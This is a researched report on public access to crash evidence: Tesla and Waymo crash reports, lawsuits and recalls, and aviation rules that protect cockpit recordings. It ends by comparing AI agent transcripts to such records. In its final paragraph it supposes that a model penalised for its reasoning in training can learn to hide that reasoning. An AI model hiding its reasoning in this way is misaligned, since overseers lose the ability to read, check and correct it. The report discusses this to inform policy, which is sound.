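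A match also doesn't show that the system caused the crash. The order counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if the driver had since taken over. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The Clute car was going 104 mph before it left the road, and police thought the driver might have had a medical episode. Only Tesla's report made the speed public, but the speed doesn't show whether the driver or the system was controlling the car.

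Matching the reports to news coverage works best for fatal crashes in places small enough that only one crash fits the report. It is of little use for the hundreds of crashes in which people were hurt but survived, since few of them make the news. Electrek campaigns for Tesla to end the redactions, but it lists the details behind its matches so readers can check them.

Electrek complains that Tesla is also selective about which crash details it releases. Tesla gave details of a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, where it could point to the driver overriding the system, but not of crashes where the system's role is unclear. It did much the same with the Mountain View logs. Now, though, Tesla sends a public agency a fuller account of every reportable crash, and the public still can't read it.

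The matches may affect what happens to the people involved. In Batavia, Illinois, a Model Y turning left hit a pickup, and a passenger in the Tesla died. Prosecutors are reviewing the case. Police who don't know that driver assistance was on may never ask Tesla for the data, and when Tesla does provide data, they may get only the company's interpretation of it. Electrek has filed public-records requests to find out which police forces received the raw telemetry.

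If the Post wins access to exact crash locations, matching will become much easier. The judge thought the privacy interests were slight because the spreadsheet does not name anyone, but an address and a month would often be enough to find the people in a crash, as Electrek has shown with less information.

### Why crash counts can't rank companies

Even if every narrative were public, the reports would not show which company's vehicles are safest, because they leave out mileage. For example, a company with 100 reported crashes in 50 million miles would have a lower crash rate (two per million miles) than a company with ten in 2 million miles (five per million).

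Outsiders sometimes calculate crashes per vehicle instead, but small fleets make the results unreliable. In the batch of robotaxi reports that Electrek covered in July 2026, Tesla had two crashes in Austin, where about 16 of its cars were active, one in Dallas, where it had seven cars, and one in Houston, where it had three. Houston had by far the most crashes per car, but one fewer crash would have reduced its rate to zero.

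Some companies voluntarily publish their mileage. Waymo had logged more than 127 million miles and reported 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology engaged. These figures should not be compared directly, because Tesla's depends partly on human drivers who step in when the system errs, and the roads and definitions of a crash may also differ. For a fair comparison, outsiders would need the mileage for each system and type of road, and information about the individual crashes counted.

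### The claim that Autosteer cut crashes by 40 percent

NHTSA can read everything that Tesla hides from the public, but a mistake the agency made in 2017 shows why outside checks still matter.

That January, NHTSA closed its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. The agency stated in its closing report that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had fallen by almost 40 percent after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. It had used mileage and air bag data from Tesla to calculate 1.3 crashes per million miles before installation and 0.8 afterwards. Tesla went on to cite the figure publicly, including in its post of 30 March 2018 about Walter Huang's death.

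Quality Control Systems, a small research company in Maryland, asked for the underlying data and had to sue under FOIA to get it. The company published its reanalysis in February 2019. The data covered 43,781 cars, but only 5,714 had complete mileage for the periods before and after Autosteer. Among those, the crash rate rose by 59 percent.

Missing mileage data can make a software update appear to reduce crashes when it didn't. If a group of cars has ten crashes in the 10 million miles before an update and ten in the 10 million miles after it, the update has made no difference. But if 4 million of the earlier miles are missing and all the crashes are counted, the earlier rate appears to be 1.67 crashes per million miles instead of 1, and the update appears to have cut the crash rate by 40 percent.

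The reanalysis doesn't show that Autosteer made driving more dangerous. Tesla objected that it used only 13 percent of the cars, and those cars may not have been typical. NHTSA had also compared the periods before and after installation without knowing whether drivers had Autosteer on when they crashed, so even complete mileage data would not have shown the effect of using it. In 2018, before the reanalysis came out, NHTSA clarified that it had not assessed the technology's effectiveness. By then, Tesla had been citing the 40 percent figure for more than a year.

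## When does released evidence lead to accountability?

Quality Control Systems had to sue to get the mileage data behind the 40 percent claim. The family of a young woman who died in Key Largo, Florida, also had to sue, and their experts then found crash data that Tesla had denied having. The family's case ended in a public verdict. Evidence can also lead to a recall, or to a settlement that pays the victims and keeps most of the evidence private.

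### The crash data that Tesla said it did not have

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, Tesla blamed the driver, who had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides and Angulo, however, were bystanders. The judge in their case let the main claims go to trial, ruling that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective.

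The plaintiffs wanted the data and video that the car recorded in the seconds before the crash. Tesla repeatedly denied having them, so the plaintiffs hired a forensic data expert, who found them. Tesla then said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

According to Gadget Review's *Tesla’s $243M Truth Bomb*, a hacker known as @greentheonly examined the car's Autopilot computer and within minutes recovered a "snapshot" of the crash. The data also showed that the car had sent the file to Tesla's servers straight after the collision. Gadget Review is a weak source for this, but the account fits how these cars work. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who reviews self-driving software, had no direct knowledge of the case but said that a Tesla "phones home after the crash" and transmits some of its operating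 data, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). An expert can therefore look for traces of the upload in the car even if the company says it has no copy.

According to Gadget Review, the snapshot showed that the car's sensors had detected the parked vehicle and the pedestrians from a substantial distance. As in Tempe, a crash that seemed to be caused by one person's inattention also involved a machine that had detected the danger and did not stop.

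The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The jury seems to have agreed, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Neither argument depended on the snapshot. The missing data may have mattered more to the punitive damages, because the jurors heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted it, but juries don't give reasons for their decisions.

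In August 2025 the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and found Tesla 33 percent responsible, which made its share about $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought its total to about $243 million. Some early accounts, such as Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025), gave the total as $329 million because they included all $129 million of the plaintiffs' losses.

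Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on Tesla's side, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court used Tesla's share of the compensation. The appeal was still undecided that month, more than seven years after the crash.

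### What NHTSA could read before the Autopilot recall

Tesla recalled Autopilot in December 2023, twenty months before the Benavides verdict, over much the same weakness that was at issue in that case. The recall did not require a jury to see the evidence, and the public had seen very little of it.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 of these, up to August 2022, they studied in-car video, data logs and the cars' event data recorders. The other 510 came from reports under the crash-reporting order over the following year. For these, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some of the crashes. Where it had neither, it decided how confident to be based on which recordings Tesla listed in the narrative.

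NHTSA built much of its case on text that Tesla was hiding from everyone else. The agency could partly check Tesla's wording, because the second set of crashes led to conclusions similar to those from the recordings.

In 211 of the 956 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died in these crashes. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 cases. In 59 of those, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. In North Carolina, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit a child who was getting off a school bus. Drivers usually braked late or not at all even though they had met Autopilot's attention requirements, which suggested that the requirements were at fault as well as the drivers.

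Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023 after discussions with NHTSA, and agreed to add software safeguards to keep drivers engaged. NHTSA published its crash analysis more than four months later. In MPR News' *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes*, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told NPR that she had seen "crash after crash after crash, predominantly Teslas". Rohan Patel, a former Tesla vice president, objected in the same report that data without context was confusing the public. But NHTSA had looked at what happened in each crash rather than just comparing totals, and the public could not do the same because Tesla had redacted the narratives.

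Tesla had updated 98.6 percent of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles by July 2025, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). But when NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had crashed and its own preliminary tests had raised concerns.

The recall affected far more cars than the verdict could, and much sooner. But victims received no money from it, and it did not establish who was responsible for any particular crash.

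### Did the school-bus videos cause the Waymo recall?

Evidence of how Waymo's driverless cars behaved around school buses came from a source the company did not control. The school district in Austin, Texas, has had cameras on all its buses since 2016 to catch drivers who pass while children are getting on or off. In the autumn of 2025 the cameras recorded Waymo cars doing this 19 times. The district later published the footage, and Waymo issued a recall the same week, which makes it look as though the footage forced the recall.

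The order of events suggests otherwise. The dates below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the agency's investigation file, NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and two reports from that week, Hoodline's *Austin ISD Video Shows Waymo Passing Stopped School Buses* (2025) and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

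| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in the Atlanta area as children get off, and a phone video of it spreads online |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 29 October | The Austin district writes to Waymo about 12 violations and $2,100 in unpaid fines |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to install a software fix outside its normal schedule |
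| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
| 20 November | The district writes again, now about 19 violations |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo whether it will file a recall |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 3 December | The Austin district publishes its videos |
| 5 December | Waymo announces the recall |

The Atlanta video led NHTSA to open an investigation. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives "Media Reports" as the prompt and lists only the incident in the video. NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The agency's crash-reporting order would not have revealed them, because it does not cover incidents in which a car passes a bus without hitting anyone.

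The district released the Austin footage the day after Waymo decided on the recall, so that release can't have caused the decision. KXAN, a local television station, had also obtained videos and may have shown some earlier. But when Tanya Topka, who ran NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask about a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025), she cited the district's letter and its count of 19 violations, not the footage. The camera evidence probably influenced the recall, but through private letters.

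Waymo says its engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. The software was supposed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an update, it could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. Waymo might well have fixed this without NHTSA or the school district. But it decided to file a recall only after NHTSA asked about one, by which time it had finished installing the fix.

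The cameras also provided an independent check on the fix. On 5 November Waymo told the district that it had updated its software. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists five violations since then. In one, a Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined. All five violations happened before the company finished installing the fix on 17 November, so they don't show that the completed fix failed.

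On 19 December a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus, according to Education Week (2026). On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that this car had stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Bus video could not have shown this exchange, so someone who saw only the footage would have blamed the software.

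Five human drivers passed the same bus. The district mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds in the first few months of the school year, so the 19 Waymo clips it released did not show how Waymo compared with human drivers. That comparison would require knowing how many times each had encountered a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times its vehicles had done so.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine why most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing its fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

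### What a settlement keeps private

Walter Huang's family settled with Tesla in 2024, six years after the Mountain View crash and before a trial, so no jury decided how much blame belonged to Tesla. The public still knows a lot about how Huang died, but only because the NTSB investigated and published its findings. The NTSB investigates few road crashes, so in most cases a lawsuit is the only way for a victim's family to get a company's internal records.

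Much of the evidence that plaintiffs get in discovery comes under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it. Discovery can require a company to hand over trade secrets, and arguing over every document would take years, so the two sides often agree that the company may mark documents as confidential. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts can then study them for that case, but usually have to return or destroy them when it ends. Much of the important material comes out in open court if the case goes to trial, but it generally stays private if the parties settle first.

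When a protective order keeps evidence secret, the next victim's family has to gather it again. An expert who has found where a car stores its crash data, or an internal email about a known fault, may be unable to tell that family's lawyer. Engineers at other carmakers can't learn from the mistake either. Some protective orders allow lawyers in similar cases to share documents, and judges could require this more often when the product is still on the road.

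After the Benavides trial, by contrast, other people could use what the plaintiffs had learned. Within days of the verdict, Koopman described in a webinar how a crashed Tesla transmits its data, and another speaker advised on preserving evidence in similar cases.

Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, Autoblog reported. A settlement would have spared the plaintiffs a long appeal and let Tesla end the case for a quarter of what the jury awarded. It would probably also have kept the story of the missing data out of the news.

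The verdict may have made this kind of evidence less likely to come out again. By February 2026 Tesla had settled at least four more Autopilot cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in California, according to Electrek (2026). It settled another over an Autopilot death that September, as Carscoops reported in *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A public verdict gives later victims more bargaining power, but a company that fears another one will pay more to avoid a trial. Those families are right to put their own interests first, but keeping the evidence private harms people who were not part of the negotiations, and only a judge or a legislature can protect them.

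### Would companies record less?

If logs can cost a company $243 million, it has a reason to keep fewer of them. Carmakers with weak telemetry already attract less attention because they learn of fewer crashes. NHTSA found that even Tesla's telemetry mostly captured crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device, and air bags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to police.

Missing records can also thwart regulators. In its investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, NHTSA thought limitations in the data could have led to under-reporting of crashes. If fear of lawsuits led companies to record less, everyone who relies on the records would be worse off, including engineers looking for faults.

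None of these cases shows that happening, though. Tesla's cars kept recording data through years of lawsuits and investigations over Autopilot. Companies need the data to improve their software, and it often helps them in court. After a Tesla on Full Self-Driving killed a motorcyclist near Seattle in 2024, police recovered data showing that the driver had pressed the accelerator and overridden the automatic braking.

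Less liability would not have helped the Benavides family either. The car had sent its recording to Tesla. Without a lawsuit, the family could not have made the company look for it, and without their own expert they might have had to accept that it did not exist. Discovery also depends on judges who will enforce it. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that in another Florida case, over the death of a 19-year-old, the family accused Tesla of repeatedly refusing to hand over records of impact tests and asked the court for sanctions that would end the case.

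The objection is stronger for what people choose to write down than for what a car's computer records automatically. An engineer worried about lawyers might leave a doubt out of an email or raise it only in conversation. Immunity for people who report failures might help with that. For automatic logs, a better answer is to set a minimum that companies must record and keep, with penalties for losing it, so that they can no longer reduce their liability by recording less.

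### Who needs to see the evidence

Some forms of accountability need only an authority with access to the evidence and the power to act on it. NHTSA got Autopilot recalled while the reports available to the public were redacted. In Tempe, prosecutors relied on phone records that police had obtained by warrant, and California suspended Cruise's permits after officials learned what its car had done. Publishing the evidence earlier would not obviously have improved any of these decisions.

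An authority can also demand far more evidence than the public is likely to see. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to provide video of each school-bus violation, from at least 30 seconds before it until at least 30 seconds after. Waymo also had to provide the paths that the software had planned and predicted, recordings of any remote assistance, and an explanation of the car's decisions. The company faced daily fines if it did not answer fully.

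Releasing evidence to the public matters most when the authority doesn't know about a problem or has made a mistake. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media, and its 40 percent figure stood until outsiders obtained the data. Other victims also need to know what earlier plaintiffs found.

People also need evidence to judge whether the authority has done enough, and they don't have it for the Waymo recall. NHTSA announced that most of the school-bus incidents it identified came after the fix, but it marked the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The public can't tell whether that means five out of eight or 50 out of 80.

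## Why does aviation publish cockpit transcripts but not the recordings?

After a US air crash, the NTSB publishes the relevant words from the cockpit but never the audio, because aviation law withholds some evidence to protect people. When NHTSA withholds crash data as confidential, it mostly protects companies. The reasoning behind the aviation rule could also justify withholding some evidence about self-driving cars and AI agents, but only evidence that exposes people in a similar way.

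### The Delta 1141 tape

In August 1988 Delta flight 1141 crashed on takeoff from Dallas, killing 14 people. The crew had not set the wing flaps and slats correctly. By November, NTSB documents had shown that the pilots broke federal rules and chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes just before takeoff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

The NTSB's transcript of the Flight 1141 cockpit recording left out 10 of its 30 minutes as irrelevant to the crash. The public heard the omitted minutes in 1989, after a Texas judge ordered the release of the tape. The recording contained screams, as well as a crew member's regret at not discussing the flight attendants' dating habits "so we could get it on the recorder in case we crashed" (Deseret News, *Flight 1141 crew joked about dating habits*).

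The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that the NTSB's five members voted unanimously to express regret at the judge's order. One member called the broadcasts "lurid entertainment". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the pilots' union wanted a law to keep such tapes private, and Congress passed one in October 1990 as part of the *Independent Safety Board Act Amendments of 1990*. The law replaced a 1982 rule that had not kept the Delta tape off the air.

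Even if the union was protecting its members from embarrassment, the tape added little about the cause that the public couldn't already have read. It mainly added the jokes and the screams. People already knew about the flaps and the chatting, and Delta had fired the three surviving crew members a month before the missing conversation came out.

The NTSB's decision to cut the ten minutes from the transcript is less clearly right. Someone trying to understand why three professionals forgot to set the flaps might reasonably want to know what they were talking about.

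### What the NTSB must publish and what it must withhold

The current rule is section 1114(c) of title 49 of the US Code, which FindLaw reproduces:

| Material from the cockpit | What the NTSB must do |
|---|---|
| Voice and video recordings | Withhold all of them from the public |
| Transcripts of speech | Publish the parts it considers relevant and withhold the rest |
| Written descriptions of video | Publish the parts it considers relevant |
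| Still images from video | Publish those it considers relevant, after hiding anything that readily identifies a person, living or dead |

The NTSB must publish this material at its public hearing on the accident or, if it doesn't hold one, when it puts most of the other factual reports in the docket. It may refer to the recordings at any time to make a safety recommendation, so it can warn of an urgent danger before then.

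The NTSB's 2001 *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* calls for a group of specialists to listen to the recording together in the agency's audio laboratory and transcribe it. The group usually includes people from the FAA, the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, and at least one member must be a pilot who knows the aircraft type. The accident crew can't take part. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, leave their electronic devices outside and hand over their notes for destruction. Transcribing half an hour of audio often takes more than a day. The group writes down words and sounds without interpreting them, and if members hear something differently, the transcript can include both versions.

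Section 1154 (available on govinfo) limits the use of cockpit recordings in lawsuits. A party normally can't obtain a recording through discovery, but a judge may allow it after reviewing the recording in private, and only if the party could not get a fair trial with the transcript alone. The judge must then restrict the recording to that case and to people who need it, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. Under this rule, the Texas judge could have given the Delta tape to the lawyers but not to broadcasters.

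Neither section forbids members of the public to post a recording that they have obtained some other way.

### How far the rule reaches into a self-driving car

Section 1114(d) gives similar protection to voice and video recordings from surface vehicles in accidents that the NTSB investigates. It refers to speech by drivers, train employees and "other operating employees" responsible for moving the vehicle, and to their conversations with company communication centres. Congress wrote it with crews in mind, so it does not fit self-driving cars well.

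The restriction on releasing recordings applies most clearly to video of a paid safety driver. The interior camera in Tempe filmed an employee whose job was to take over the car, so the NTSB probably could not have released that video. The Tempe police could, because the statute restricts only the NTSB.

The private owner of a Tesla is a driver but not an employee, and the phrase "other operating employees" suggests that Congress was thinking of people at work. Passengers are not on the list of speakers, but they may still have some protection. The section bars release of "any part" of a vehicle's voice or video recording, and it isn't clear whether the list limits that ban or only the ban on releasing transcripts. On the broadest reading, the NTSB could not release even video of the road ahead.

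A remote operator who drives the car is responsible for its movement and so seems to qualify. But the Waymo assistant in Michigan who wrongly answered "No" was responding to a software prompt, which is hardly a conversation between an operating employee and a communication centre.

The section does not stop the NTSB from publishing sensor and decision logs, because they are neither voice nor video recordings. Camera images stored in a sensor log are harder to classify.

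### The international rule

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standard for investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. Paragraph 5.12 of the annex limits the use of certain records to investigating accidents. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains how this protection works.

Cockpit voice and image recordings and their transcripts have the most protection. This protection applies from the moment of the accident, no matter who holds the material, and continues after the final report.

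**Other sensitive records** are protected only while the investigating authority has them. They include witness statements, communications between the people operating the aircraft, medical information, air traffic control recordings, investigators' opinions and draft reports. A court that wants a pilot's medical records can still ask the pilot's doctor. ICAO advises investigators to keep only copies where they can, so that others can get the originals from their sources.

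Flight data, such as the aircraft's speed and control settings, is not protected in an accident investigation, although other ICAO rules restrict its use in day-to-day operations.

Each country must name an authority, such as a court, to decide on requests for protected records. It may allow disclosure only if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. If someone wants a record for a lawsuit or prosecution, the authority must first find that an important disputed fact can't be settled without it.

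An appendix to Annex 13 lists nine factors to weigh in deciding whether to release a record. They include why the record exists, what the requester wants to do with it, whether the people in it consent, whether removing names would protect them, and whether someone needs it urgently to prevent a serious risk to life. Another factor is whether there are signs of gross negligence or a crime.

If a newspaper asks for a witness statement, for example, ICAO suggests that the authority consider whether the public could properly understand the accident without it. If not, that favours release, but the authority may still refuse if release would be likely to make future witnesses say less. Public curiosity alone is generally not enough. The authority must not release cockpit audio or images to the public, however it weighs these factors, but it can include transcripts in the final report where they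 are relevant.

ICAO's audits found that only about 49 percent of countries had legislation against disclosing cockpit recordings, according to SKYbrary (2020), an aviation safety reference site. Annex 13 doesn't define the recordings it protects. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, wants the annex to cover any recording made in a cockpit, on any device. The NTSB's handbook already gives the same protection to any audio found on board, including on a passenger's camcorder.

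The European Union's law on air accident investigations, Regulation 996/2010, also requires disclosure to be weighed against the harm it could do. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026), which backs the latest amendment, acknowledges that Annex 13 still shapes that law.

ICAO adopted that amendment in March 2026, and it applies from November 2028. It makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. New guidance also suggests giving the public verified facts promptly when a conflict of interest could undermine trust in an investigation.

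### Reasons for keeping the audio private

Privacy is the strongest reason. A cockpit microphone picks up everything the crew says at work, including remarks that have nothing to do with the accident. Pilots can't leave the cockpit to talk privately, and those who die can't explain what they meant.

ICAO also argues that pilots who don't trust the protections may talk less freely while flying, which could be dangerous. This is plausible but hard to test. The Delta crew knew that cockpit talk could reach the press, because one of them mentioned that this had happened after a Continental crash in Denver. They kept joking anyway. One crew is weak evidence, but pilots in an emergency also have a much stronger reason to talk than to stay silent.

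Candour is a better reason to protect interviews than to protect recordings. A recorder runs whether or not the pilots trust the investigators, but a witness who doesn't trust them can leave things out. If investigators promise confidentiality and a court then publishes the statement, the next witness has good reason to say less.

A recording of people dying can also distress their families much more than a transcript does. ICAO recognises that some relatives may still want to listen, but the US ban on public disclosure gives them no right to. Playing the recording privately to close relatives would not put it on television, though relatives of different crew members might disagree about who should hear it.

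The need to protect the investigation is a better reason to delay releasing a recording than to withhold it permanently. Early release can influence witnesses and lead the public to settle on a cause before investigators have checked it. These risks have mostly passed once investigators publish their final report, and the only remaining reasons to withhold the recording are privacy, grief and the effect on future crews.

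Journalists and other outsiders mainly object that they have to trust the agency to decide which words are relevant, and that they can't hear how anyone said them. The care that goes into an NTSB transcript partly answers this objection, but only when the agency publishes the words in full.

### One paraphrased exchange on Air India flight 171

India's investigators did not publish a transcript in their preliminary report on Air India flight 171, which crashed on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. The report, released a month later, established that the fuel supply to both engines of the Boeing Dreamliner had been cut off soon after takeoff. It also paraphrased a conversation in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not.

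The Independent noted that this left unclear which pilot asked the question, when he asked it, what his exact words were, and whether he meant the position of the fuel switches or the state of the engines.

People drew different conclusions from the incomplete information. Stewarts' *Air India flight 171 crash* (2025), from a law firm handling claims over the crash, read the report as showing that neither pilot had cut the fuel on purpose. On 17 July, Reuters cited a source familiar with US officials' early assessment as saying the recording supported the view that the captain had cut the fuel. The next day Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, called recent media reports premature and speculative, according to GDN Online's *NTSB chair says media reports on Air India crash are speculative, premature*.

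Air India's chief executive, Campbell Wilson, complained in a staff memo that the report had set off a new round of speculation, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Others thought the investigators had published too little. Petersen (2025), in *Air India Report Wildly Incomplete Raises Questions*, saw no technical reason to withhold the full transcript, since investigators had downloaded the recording.

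Even without the conversation, the fuel switches would have led people to speculate about what the pilots had done. But the paraphrase made the speculation worse because it implied blame without giving readers enough information to judge. The investigators could have published the exact words with times and speakers, or waited until they were sure of them. If they weren't yet certain who was speaking, it would have helped to say so.

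The NTSB could not correct the record by publishing what it knew, because US law bars it from releasing records of a foreign investigation until the country conducting it publishes its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first. Keeping a recording secret works much less well when people who know what is on it start to talk. In this case, an unnamed source could give the press an interpretation of the recording that nobody outside the investigation could check.

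### The sound recovered from a picture

On 4 November 2025, an engine came off the wing of UPS flight 2976 as the plane took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground. KION reported that the NTSB published a transcript of the cockpit recording among thousands of pages of evidence at a two-day hearing in May 2026.

The NTSB also published an image representing the recorded sound, which investigators had used to analyze a high-pitched ringing they couldn't identify. Scott Manley, an engineer and pilot who makes videos about such subjects, suggested on social media that the NTSB had accidentally released the audio. Some of his followers took this as a challenge. One who knew nothing about audio used AI tools to turn the image back into approximate sound in about ten minutes, according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit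 audio recordings private*. He kept the result to himself, but others posted theirs.

On 21 May the NTSB closed its entire online docket system, according to *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots’ voices*. NTSB's *Docket Status* said the agency was examining the scope of the problem. "Nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture," a spokesperson told reporters, Seattle Medium reported. Homendy called posts using the audio "disgusting" and "manipulated" and urged social media companies to remove them. The OECD's incident monitor classed the episode as an AI incident because it violated privacy and could disrupt the investigation, according to *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026).

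By the end of May the NTSB had restored most of the dockets, including the one for the UPS crash, but 41 were still under review. The agency said it had evaluated additional safeguards but did not describe them. It continued to publish what cockpit recorders contain. In September it was preparing to release a readout from an Amazon Air cargo plane's cockpit recorder after a crash that killed five people, as ABC News' *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (2026) reported.

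Manley thought the pilots sounded calmer and more professional in the recovered audio than he had expected from reading the transcript. That is a fair objection to relying on text alone, though the audio was an approximation that nobody outside the investigation could compare with the original. Someone could also alter such a file to make the crew sound panicked, and listeners would have no way to tell.

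Manley later said he should have told the NTSB privately, and he thought the agency should not have published the image. But outside experts might have used it to help identify the ringing, which investigators had still not explained. An agency that withholds every image of this kind will protect crews better but get less help from the public. Closing the dockets also kept people from reading the evidence from thousands of unrelated investigations for several days.

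The same thing could happen to other evidence that looks safe to release. A company might blur a face or remove a name from a log, and someone could later recover the face with a better tool or the name by matching the log with other data.

### Which reasons apply to machine records

A self-driving car records both its crew and its machinery. Aviation treats recordings of the crew differently from data about the machinery, and most of the evidence about why the car's software acted as it did is data about the machinery.

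| Evidence | Closest match in aviation | Reasons for protection that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and decision logs | Flight data | Integrity of the investigation, for a limited time; privacy where people appear in the data |
| Interior video and audio of a safety driver | Cockpit recordings | Privacy, grief and, where there is conversation, candour |
| Video and audio of passengers | Recordings from passengers' own devices | Privacy and grief |
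| Exchanges with remote operators | Communications between crew and dispatchers | Privacy and candour |

Machine logs have the weakest claim to confidentiality. Software has no privacy or relatives to protect, and the prospect of publication won't make it record less. A company may decide to record less, but a minimum recording requirement would address that. Logs may also contain trade secrets. ICAO recognises that commercial information is sensitive, but leaves its protection to other laws rather than Annex 13. The privacy of cockpit recordings is therefore not a good reason for a company to withhold its decision logs.

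A short delay in releasing the log may still be justified, because a safety driver who reads it before an interview could fit their account to it, even without meaning to. In Tempe, Vasquez told investigators that she had not been using her phones, and the later records were useful partly because investigators could check her statement against them. Once investigators have interviewed the main witnesses, this reason for delay no longer applies.

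Safety drivers have much the same claim to privacy as pilots, because a camera films them throughout the working day and they have little choice about it. The candour argument is weaker for a driver who has nobody to talk to. The Tempe crash also suggests that a written account can inform people better than footage. The public learned more about Vasquez's supervision of the car from the count of how often she looked down than from a few seconds of her startled face. Without any footage, outsiders would have had to trust whoever did the counting, but a court or an independent expert could check the count against the video without putting the video online.

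**Passengers** have a stronger claim to privacy than the driver because they are customers and don't operate the car. Their conversations will rarely help explain a crash. If something they did matters, such as pressing a stop button, it can be described in a sentence. Consent carries weight in ICAO's test, so if a passenger wants footage of their own crash released, it usually should be, as long as this doesn't expose other people in the video.

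Remote operators, like dispatchers, need to be able to admit confusion to a colleague, which is a good reason to protect their wider conversation. But their instructions to the car can be part of the cause of a failure. The NTSB published the question that the Waymo car sent and the remote assistant's one-word answer, without naming the assistant. Readers learned that a person had made the mistake, but the story didn't become about that person.

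Video of the road also raises the question of grief, but the people it shows are often victims or bystanders who never agreed to ride in the car or work for the company. Investigators can obscure faces and injuries and still show where everyone was.

An AI agent's transcript mixes several of these categories. The commands it ran are like flight data, while a user's messages and private files are closer to a passenger's conversation. The model's written reasoning is the only machine record for which candour might matter, since a model penalised for its reasoning in training can learn to hide it. Publication alone doesn't have this effect, but embarrassing transcripts could lead a developer to train its models to produce more presentable reasoning, which would make later transcripts less useful.

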